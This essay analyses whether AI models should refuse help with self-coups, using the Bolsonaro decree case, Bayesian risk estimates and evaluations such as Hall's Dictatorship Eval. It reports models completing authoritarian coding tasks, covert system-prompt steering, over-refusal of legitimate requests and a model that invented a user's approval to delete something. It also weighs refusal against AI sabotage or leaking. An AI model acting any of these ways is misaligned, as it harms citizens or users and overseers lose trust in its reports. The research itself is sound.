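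Freire Gomes testified that on 7 December an adviser read the commanders the opening paragraphs of a document, which Bolsonaro described as a study. Freire Gomes insisted that its content was similar to the draft's, not identical, which fits the draft's reference to 12 December, five days after that meeting. Other meetings followed, with more concrete measures. The newspaper Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that Justice Alexandre de Moraes stressed in his vote that the navy chief, Almir Garnier, was the only commander to put his troops at Bolsonaro's disposal.

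Investigators believed one version of the decree also ordered the arrest of Supreme Court justices, including Moraes, though the draft from Torres's house does not. Prosecutors accused Filipe Martins, a presidential adviser, of writing the coup decree. Correio Braziliense reported that Bolsonaro told the court Martins had come to him with a lawyer who brought a draft decree and a study of Article 142, which concerns the armed forces. Bolsonaro's supporters read that article as letting the military settle disputes between branches of government, an interpretation the Supreme Court has since rejected.

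On 11 September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months in prison, and Torres and Garnier to 24 years each, according to Labour Solidarity's *Brazil's Supreme Court Sentences Bolsonaro to 27 Years for Attempted Coup*. Moraes concluded that from July 2021 to January 2023 the group had used state institutions to spread disinformation, attack the electoral courts and prepare emergency measures (Correio Braziliense's summary of his vote). Cármen Lúcia pointed out that Bolsonaro and Torres had both signed the 2021 law that made attempting a coup a crime. Both men's convictions became final on 25 November 2025 (Moraes, 2025). In December the panel sentenced Martins to 21 years (Correio Braziliense, *STF condena núcleo 2 do golpe*, 2025).

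Justice Luiz Fux cast the only vote to acquit Bolsonaro, in a 429-page opinion. Critics of the trial fairly object that Moraes led the case against the plotters even though he had presided over the electoral court during the election and was one of the plot's alleged targets. But the strongest evidence on the decree comes from the army's commander and from Bolsonaro's admission that he saw a draft, so it does not depend on Moraes.

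Bolsonaro may serve much less than his full sentence. *STF forma maioria pela Dosimetria que beneficia Bolsonaro* (Pugliesi, 2026) reports that by 6 December 2026 a majority of the Supreme Court had voted to uphold a law that could shorten the sentences for these crimes. Justices can still change their votes until voting ends on 15 December. The law would leave the convictions in place, but his lawyers hope it will let him move to a less restrictive prison regime in 2028.

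### Which clauses a lawyer could save

| Clause in the draft | Could it become lawful? |
|---|---|
| 30 days, renewable once | It already matches the constitution |
| Limits on detention | Yes, if the judge must release anyone whose arrest is illegal |
| A "headquarters" with no clear boundary | Yes, by naming particular places |
| No mention of Congress | Yes, by sending the decree to Congress within 24 hours and ending it if Congress votes no |
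| Access to the judges' past messages | No; that would need a proper criminal investigation and a court's permission |
| A commission run by the Defence Ministry to review the election | No; the electoral courts have that task |
| Suspension of court rulings | No |

All these repairs depend on there being a danger serious enough to justify a state of defence, and the draft names none. Leading jurists told the press in January 2023 that the document had no legal basis, because the constitution gives the executive no role in supervising elections, according to The Irish Times' *Bolsonaro's administration was preparing to overturn his defeat, investigation reveals* (2023).

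A lawyer could fix some of the decree's clauses, but those were the ones the plotters needed least. Without control of the electoral court and protection from judges, the decree would have done little except restrict a few rights around an office building for a month. Anyone who honestly wanted the votes checked could ask the electoral court. Bolsonaro's party did so in November 2022, and Moraes rejected its request within a day and fined its coalition almost 23 million reais. A party may reasonably resent such a ruling, but a president can't lawfully respond by taking over the court.

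### From signs to probabilities

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the choice of warning sign matters. It is easiest to use with odds, since the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that 2 percent of requests for help with an emergency measure come from people preparing a self-coup and the rest concern lawful emergencies. This figure and the others below are illustrative, not measured. The starting odds of a self-coup are 2 to 98, or about 0.02. If talk of an internal enemy is twice as common in self-coup requests as in lawful ones, it raises the odds to about 0.04, a probability of about 4 percent. If blocking the legislature is 30 times as common, it raises the starting odds on its own to about 0.61, a probability of 38 percent. If the measure also disables the reviewing body,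 and this raises the odds another fivefold, they reach about 3.06, a probability of 75 percent.

The same calculation for 1,000 requests, of which 20 are for self-coups, looks like this:

| Sign in the request | Self-coups with the sign | Lawful emergencies with the sign | Probability of a self-coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal enemy | 16 of 20 | 392 of 980 | 4% |
| Blocked legislature | 12 of 20 | About 20 of 980 | 38% |
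| Blocked legislature and disabled reviewing body | 9 of 20 | About 3 of 980 | 75% |

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several signs is correct only if the signs are independent within each group. Among self-coups, knowing that the legislature is closed must not change the chance that the courts are also disabled, and the same must hold among lawful emergencies. In practice these signs tend to occur together, because the legislature is often the reviewing body itself and someone who plans to close one institution usually plans to disable the other.

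The calculation therefore uses a ratio of only 5 for the disabled reviewing body, which assumes that when the legislature is already blocked, this sign is five times as common in self-coups as in lawful emergencies. Giving the second sign a ratio of 30 as well, as though it were unrelated to the first, would raise the probability to 95 percent. If the second sign always accompanied the first, the probability would stay at 38 percent. An AI that counted ten overlapping signs as ten separate pieces of evidence would become almost certain without good reason.

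The starting figure matters just as much. If only one request in a thousand concerned a self-coup, the same two signs would give a probability of 13 percent instead of 75. The figure might be even lower for a public chatbot, whose users include students, novelists and game designers who often invent scenarios in which a parliament is closed. It would be higher for a system that a president's office uses, at least for requests about decrees. An AI that knows where it is deployed can therefore make a better estimate than one that has only the text of the request.

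### False alarms and missing facts

Under the illustrative figures, an AI that refused every request mentioning an internal enemy would turn away 392 lawful users to stop 16 self-coups. If it refused only when the legislature was blocked, it would turn away about 20 lawful users and stop 12. Most of its refusals would still be mistakes, and it would miss eight self-coups.

Even the strong signs have innocent explanations. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several legislatures stopped sitting, and a parliamentary clerk might have asked for help with the rules. A short request may not make clear whether the members chose to adjourn or the executive ordered them to leave, and that difference matters a great deal. In January 2023, journalists who wanted a translation of the Brazilian draft had to supply the same text as someone who wanted it polished for signature.

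An AI also has limited knowledge of events. A model trained on data from before February 2022 could not have confirmed from memory that Russia had invaded Ukraine, so a genuine request to draft martial law on the morning of the invasion might have seemed made up. A news search would have solved that problem, but it would be much less useful in a capital where soldiers are already in the newsrooms, as they were in Lima in 1992. Users can also lie about who they are, and it is easy to claim to be preparing a law-school exercise.

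These limits are another reason to rely on the signs about review. An AI may be unable to find out whether a rebellion is imminent, but it can usually tell from the decree and the constitution who could end the measure.

### Responses short of refusal

How sure an AI should be before it refuses depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let F be the harm of refusing a lawful request and M the harm of helping a self-coup. Refusing does less expected harm once the probability of a self-coup exceeds F/(F + M). If M is nine times F, the threshold is 10 percent, so an AI should refuse a request that has a 38 percent chance of aiding a self-coup, even though most people making such requests are innocent. M should include only the harm that the AI's help adds. That harm may be small for a decree any competent lawyer could write, and larger for software the plotters could not build themselves.

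Answering a question takes an honest user perhaps a minute, so it makes sense for an AI to ask one even when the probability of misuse is much too low to justify refusing. The most useful question is who can end the measure before it expires, and how. The AI can also ask whether the legislature will keep sitting and which article of the constitution authorises a particular clause. Someone drafting a real emergency measure will need these answers anyway.

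A plotter can lie when asked about a decree's limits, so the AI should offer to write the stated limits into the document. In the Brazilian case, it would have offered to add a sentence ending the state of defence as soon as Congress rejected it. An honest drafter loses nothing by accepting, but a plotter has to either refuse, which is a warning sign, or accept a text that opponents and hesitant officers can later quote.

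If the answers are unsatisfactory, an AI has several further options:

- It can point out the conflict with the constitution and explain what a lawful measure would look like.
- It can draft the lawful parts, with an end date and a vote in the legislature, and leave out the clause that disables the courts.
- It can discuss the law and history of such measures without producing a decree ready for signature.
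- It can decline work that has no lawful version, such as a backdated signature page or a plan to keep members out of parliament.

General Freire Gomes responded similarly in December 2022. By his account, he told Bolsonaro that there was no sign of fraud, that Bolsonaro could be held legally responsible for the measures and even go to prison, and that he should think about "the day after", because one exceptional measure would lead to others. Freire Gomes denied threatening to arrest Bolsonaro. He said that Bolsonaro agreed and did not raise the subject with him again.

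The general had an obvious interest in describing himself as firm, but his account is plausible. It suggests that a clear warning can have some effect before anyone signs anything. But a leader who is warned can take the plan to someone more willing, and the navy chief had offered his troops. Similarly, a user who gets an unwelcome answer from one AI can open a new conversation or try another model in seconds.

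Partial help is also risky. The limits on detention made the Brazilian draft look more respectable, so an AI that wrote only those clauses would have contributed to that appearance. A plotter can also learn from an AI's questions which clauses attract attention and are better left for a separate document. An AI that notices a clause suspending court rulings should therefore not polish the rest of the decree, even if each remaining article is lawful by itself.

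## How AI models respond and whether they should refuse

Some current AI models refuse almost every explicit request to help a would-be dictator, while others comply with nearly all of them. Even careful models have missed an authoritarian purpose when the request looked like routine programming. Researchers have tested models on surveillance, propaganda and rule-breaking far more than on emergency decrees, so their results are only indirect evidence of how a model would respond to a presidential aide preparing a self-coup.

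### The Dictatorship Eval

In March 2026 the Stanford political scientist Andy Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 on 138 scenarios modelled on what authoritarian governments have done. The prompts had six levels of difficulty, from blunt requests to disguised ones. Other AI models graded each response out of 5, and no model graded its own. A score of 4 or more counted as resistance, meaning the model had refused or meaningfully resisted the harmful part. Hall had not yet compared the grades with those of human raters.

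Claude and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted requests that developed over several messages, while DeepSeek complied with all of these. All the models complied somewhat more often when the wording was euphemistic.

At the hardest level, the models were asked to do ordinary programming tasks on software with a plainly authoritarian purpose. All five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database and improved a system that flagged criticism of government officials. Claude added logging to software that gave worse answers to people it had identified as critics of a company. In another task, Claude raised a "significant concern" but did the work anyway. It refused outright in one rare case, when the code was meant to identify political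 dissidents and disrupt their activities.

None of Hall's examples involves a state of emergency, martial law or the closure of a parliament, and several concern companies, not governments. In the closest example, Grok fulfilled a request for a court reform that would end judicial independence "while appearing to modernize the judiciary". The programming result still matters for self-coups, because plotters may need an AI's help most with software.

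### Later scores

Hall has since extended the test. By 20 July 2026 his public leaderboard covered 20 models, 103 scenarios kept separate from the published ones, and nine levels of difficulty, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. It included these scores:

| Model | Scenarios resisted |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88.3% |
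| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.0% |

Some models now resist harmful programming requests much more often. When a series of programming requests gradually became more harmful, Claude Fable 5 resisted in 22 of 24 scenarios. But Claude Opus 4.6 resisted in 71.4 percent of these scenarios, after complying with almost all the programming tasks in March. Because the model was the same, its higher rate must come mainly from the change in the test. A harmful purpose may be easier to notice when it emerges over several requests than when it is part of the background to a single bug fix. Some models still had difficulty with harm hidden in a data file, and Claude Opus 4.8 resisted in only 12 of 24 such scenarios.

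Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic now uses the test to train its models as well as evaluate them, and that Opus 4.8 improved on it. On the July leaderboard, Opus 4.8 was behind Opus 4.7 by only two scenarios out of 103. Training on a test can teach a model to recognise the test, so Hall wants more scenarios that developers have never seen.

The leaderboard measures only how often models resist authoritarian requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. It does not measure whether a model that refuses to help close a parliament would still help a government draft a lawful emergency decree for a flood.

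### Refusing the people who resist

A self-coup also creates rules that people have good reason to break. Newspapers in Guatemala defied Serrano's censors in 1993, and today their editors might ask an AI how to do it. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, tested how models treat such requests. They used an AI to generate 1,290 cases in which a user wants help breaking a rule, with 19 kinds of authority ranging from national governments to landlords. In most cases the rule has an obvious defect:

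- the body that imposed it had no right to do so
- its content is unjust or absurd
- officials apply it unfairly
- the user has a compelling reason for an exception

A control group of cases involves fair rules that nobody should help to evade.

One study tested 18 model versions from seven families. Across 19,430 responses about defective rules, the models gave usable help only 24.6 percent of the time. They helped in 4.2 percent of the control cases, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. They helped most often, 32.9 percent of the time, when the rule came from an illegitimate authority.

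Many of the cases required knowledge that is dangerous in itself, such as how to get past computer security, which could explain some refusals. But the models also refused 59.6 percent of the cases that did not require such knowledge. In more than half of all their refusals, they discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed but still declined to help.

Simply making models more willing to help would not solve this. Grok 4 helped with 58 percent of requests to get round defective rules, but also with a third of requests to get round fair ones. The GPT-5.4 versions refused about nine requests in ten. Together with Hall's results, this suggests that GPT-5.4 improves software that flags criticism of officials but usually refuses to help someone get round an unjust rule.

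Only 24 of the 1,290 cases involve a national government without legitimate authority. The study kept only cases in which a moderate observer would see the injustice at once, but people often disagree about a self-coup on its first day. It also excluded requests for help with a formal complaint or a lawsuit, so a model that refuses to help someone evade a censor might still help that person challenge the censor in court.

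In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write material criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of the requests about countries that restrict political freedom, compared with 14 percent of those about freer countries.

### When the government writes the instructions

An organisation that builds a service on an AI model usually writes a system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) tested whether a system prompt could make models promote authoritarian views. They measured these views with social science questionnaires, short scenarios with a choice of actions, and 1,000 ordinary writing tasks on political subjects.

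Without special instructions, the models often agreed with authoritarian statements in the questionnaires but rarely expressed such views in the writing tasks, where the highest rate was about 8 percent. When the researchers prompted the models to push authoritarian views secretly, 15 of the 17 became more authoritarian, and the effect was very large in the writing tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to cooperate. YandexGPT 5 changed little, for reasons the researchers could not explain.

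AuAu measures the opinions models express, not their willingness to assist a self-coup by, for example, helping to arrest legislators. It does suggest that Hall's and *Blind Refusal*'s results may overstate how often the same models would resist inside a government. Hall and *Blind Refusal* used no system prompt, but a ministry would write its own and could describe every task as authorised national security work.

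Anthropic's own tests suggest that progress in resisting misuse is uneven. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model cooperates with misuse less than any other the company tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, followed in September and reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. The tests cover many kinds of misuse, but false claims of authorisation are particularly useful in a self-coup because an aide could tell the AI that the constitutional court has approved the plan.

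### The argument from many hands

The main argument for refusal is that leaders who seize power illegally have always needed many other people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025). A president cannot personally guard a parliament, run a censor's office and search government records for opponents. Soldiers, officials and technicians have to do these things, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. A president who expects this must win over enough of them beforehand or give up the plan.

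If AI systems could do these jobs and obeyed only the leader, this obstacle would disappear. Davidson and his co-authors also worry about AI systems with secret loyalties, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. A head of state may not need secrecy, because replacing officials with software can look like ordinary modernisation. An automated system that approved any flight the president ordered would not have delayed the helicopters in Seoul for 40 minutes, as one colonel did in 2024.

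Today, this argument supports refusing some tasks more than others. Drafting has rarely been the obstacle to a self-coup. In 1933, Frick's officials used older texts to produce the Reichstag Fire Decree in a day. Today's chatbots also cannot replace the troops who surround a parliament. But they can already do much of the office work that would otherwise take hundreds of people, such as matching names to addresses, reading intercepted messages or writing individual dismissal letters. Refusing that work would do more to slow a self-coup than refusing to polish a speech.

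Even an AI that refuses is an imperfect replacement for a reluctant official. Officers in different units decide separately, so a lie that fools one colonel may not fool the next, whereas copies of one model tend to decide alike, so an excuse that works on one will probably work on thousands. AI systems also take shortcuts. Anthropic describes an incident in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and met the requirement by quoting words the user had never written. Such behaviour was rare, and the model was only trying to finish its task, but an AI that invents an approval is no safeguard against a leader who skips consultation. These are reasons to keep people in the most sensitive posts as well as to train AI to refuse.

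### Who gave the company a veto?

One objection to refusal, which Hall sets out fairly, is that elected governments have a claim to decide how to govern that AI companies lack. A country already has voters, courts and legislators to control its officials. If a private company's model refuses an official's request, the company inserts its own judgment into that system without being accountable to voters.

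This dispute has already broken out in the United States. In early 2026 Anthropic set firm limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order.

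The objection that a refusal amounts to a veto over the government is weaker when the government has alternatives. A government can use another printer if one declines a job, and a ministry can write its own decree if a model refuses to. But if a government comes to depend on one or two models for most of its work, a refusal could stop it from acting in a real crisis. A company could also abuse the power to refuse, for instance by making its models less helpful to a government that wants to regulate it. Companies can reduce both risks by publishing narrow rules in advance and applying them equally to every government, including friendly ones.

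A developer's rules also don't show whether the company deserves trust. Hall points out that AI companies are accumulating capital and political influence and could use their systems to their own advantage. A rule against helping to seize power illegitimately should therefore apply to requests from the developer's executives too.

### Mistakes about legitimacy

A second objection is that AI models often lack the facts they would need to judge a request. In Hall's example, an official who asks for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" might be improving a public service or building a system to punish dissent. An AI that refused everything ambiguous would be useless for most government work. Hall argues that models should first get better at recognising what they are helping to build, and that laws, contracts and democratic institutions should then determine how they respond.

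Missing facts matter most in an emergency, when there is little time to supply them. An AI that wrongly refused to draft Ukraine's martial law decree in 2022 would probably have done little harm, since officials had a law and precedents to work from. The harm would be much larger if the AI were running hospitals or air defences, where even a short refusal could lead to deaths.

An AI that cares about democracy can be vulnerable to false claims that democracy is in danger. Suppose an aide writes that opposition members are planning a coup in the chamber tonight, and asks the AI to draft an order for police to keep them out until morning. An AI that helps whenever it expects a good result for democracy might agree, as many of Fujimori's and Saied's supporters did. A model could also make the opposite mistake and refuse to help a lawful president respond to a real attack, because it searched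 for news and found that a foreign intelligence service had filled the internet with reports that he was staging a self-coup.

Both examples count more against broad judgments of legitimacy than against refusal. An AI with a firm rule against helping to keep legislators out of parliament would not need to decide whether the aide's story was true. It could still help arrange guards for the building, request arrest warrants from a judge or find a secure place for the legislature to meet. The rule would sometimes be wrong, for example if armed attackers really were among the members. But governments rarely need an AI to help them shut a legislature, and people could still do it if they had to.

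Refusal is also much less dangerous than active resistance. An AI that refuses leaves the decision with people, who can do the work themselves or explain why the AI is mistaken. An AI that secretly sabotages a decree, alerts the press or locks officials out of their computers would be exercising power of its own, and someone could use a false story to turn it against a lawful government. The argument from many hands does not require active resistance, since most of the officials whose refusals mattered in past self-coups only declined to act.

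### Obeying the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when the person instructing them wants them to break it. This would take most judgments about legitimacy away from both the AI and its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which will break the law out of loyalty to the person instructing them. They consider henchmen especially dangerous in government, where officials' refusal to carry out illegal orders has long limited what leaders can do.

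This proposal answers much of the complaint about private vetoes. Elected legislatures make the law and courts interpret it, so a company that trains its AI to obey the law is not imposing its own politics. Officials and soldiers already have a similar duty. Current models do not reliably meet this standard. Aithos' *Claude Opus 4.8 still violates EU law, but less often than predecessors* reports that Opus 4.8 complied with European Union law in 63 percent of tests in which it worked as an agent. Opus 4.7, the best performer in the earlier tests, complied in 54 percent.

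A self-coup poses a harder problem because it changes the law, or appears to. Fujimori's Decree Law 25418 suspended every law that conflicted with it, so an AI that accepted the decree would have had no further grounds to refuse. It would have treated the judges' dismissal as lawful and a petition from one of them as a nuisance.

The obvious fix is to have the AI check whether a new decree is valid under the law in force before it. Fujimori's decree fails this check, and Zelensky's declaration of martial law passes. But comparing this check with a test of whether others can still end the measure shows that it has weaknesses too. The table assumes the AI knows the relevant facts.

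| Request for help with | If the AI treats the new measure as law | If it applies the earlier law | If it checks whether others can still end the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Reichstag Fire Decree, February 1933 | Help | Help, with doubts about paragraph 2 | Help |
| The Enabling Act, March 1933 | Help | Doubtful, because the government had illegally excluded members | Refuse |
| Decree Law 25418, Peru 1992 | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
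| Martial law in Ukraine, February 2022 | Help | Help | Help |
| A flood emergency kept going a week past its constitutional deadline | Help, if a new decree extends it | Refuse | Help, if parliament can still end it |

The Reichstag Fire Decree is a hard case because its text looked lawful. An AI helping Interior Minister Wilhelm Frick's officials draft it probably could not have caught the abuses, but it could have caught them later if officials had asked it to compile arrest lists of elected legislators.

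The flood emergency shows the opposite problem, since many unlawful emergencies are probably failures of procedure rather than attempts to seize power. An AI model that refused to help repair flood defences because a deadline had passed would do more harm than good. It would do better to point out the missed deadline and offer to draft a request for parliament's approval.

A leader can also change the law through valid procedures. If a loyal legislature lawfully removes the constitutional court's judges, every later decree may be legal. A law-following AI would still block illegal shortcuts, forcing the leader to use slower methods that opponents can contest. This helps, but it offers little protection once the leader controls the courts.

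### Tests of process and review

The January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants its models to have, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help with them even if the request comes from Anthropic. It forbids outright any help with the most extreme attempts. For less clear cases, it lists questions to consider, including whether someone is gaining power through a fair process or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment.

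These questions help where a decree has changed the law. Anthropic does not want Claude's support for checks and balances to depend on current law requiring them. Tunisia's Decree 117 barred anyone from asking a court to annul the president's decrees, and this would count against the decree even if Tunisian law allowed such a ban. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat a persuasive argument for helping someone gain illegitimate power as a sign of possible manipulation. This is a sensible defence against an aide who claims that closing parliament will save democracy.

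A word such as "fair" leaves much to the model's judgment. Castillo's supporters thought Congress had treated him unfairly, while his opponents thought his attempt to dissolve it was unfair. The strongest warning signs, such as an order that stops a legislature from meeting, leave less room for dispute.

OpenAI revised its public rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. OpenAI says models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries it sets and subject to human oversight, and that a user's instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people value. It reasons that more capable models will need judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

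In a self-coup, the instructions are usually clear, and the problem is the intent behind them. If an aide asks a model to write a clause suspending court rulings, faithfulness to the aide favours writing it, while human agency and harm minimisation favour refusing, because the clause takes away other people's means of objecting. The outcome therefore depends on OpenAI's firm boundaries and on how the model weighs these values. Editions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 included a rule against using the models to erode participation in civic processes. That rule would plainly cover cancelling an election, but it is less clear whether it covers an order that disables a court.

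A model guided by general values is harder to get around than one given a list of forbidden clauses, because a plotter can read the list and word a decree to avoid it. But the model's behaviour is also harder to predict and to check from outside. Predictability matters a great deal for requests about emergency powers, because a lawful government needs to know before a crisis what an AI will help with. Outsiders also need a definite rule to test whether the developer applies it equally.

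The best case is for a short public list of refusals, with ordinary help for everything else:

- orders or software meant to keep a legislature, court or electoral authority from doing its work
- lists of legislators, judges or election officials to arrest or dismiss outside the legal procedure
- false records of a consultation, vote or signature

A rule like this would let an AI help with curfews, evacuations, troop movements and the great majority of emergency decrees without having to judge whether the danger was real or the president sincere. It should also protect people who oppose a decree by having the AI help a member of parliament find out how to convene a session elsewhere, or help a lawyer challenge the decree, instead of treating the decree as beyond question.

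Such a rule would still miss decrees like the one of February 1933, and nobody has tested how reliably current models could follow it. It would also bind only the models whose developers adopt it. A ministry refused by Claude Fable 5 could turn to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which resisted about one in nine of Hall's scenarios. A government that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can retrain it to stop refusing. Hall argues in Free Systems that the head of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's safeguards, and that limits on such people must come from outside the model.
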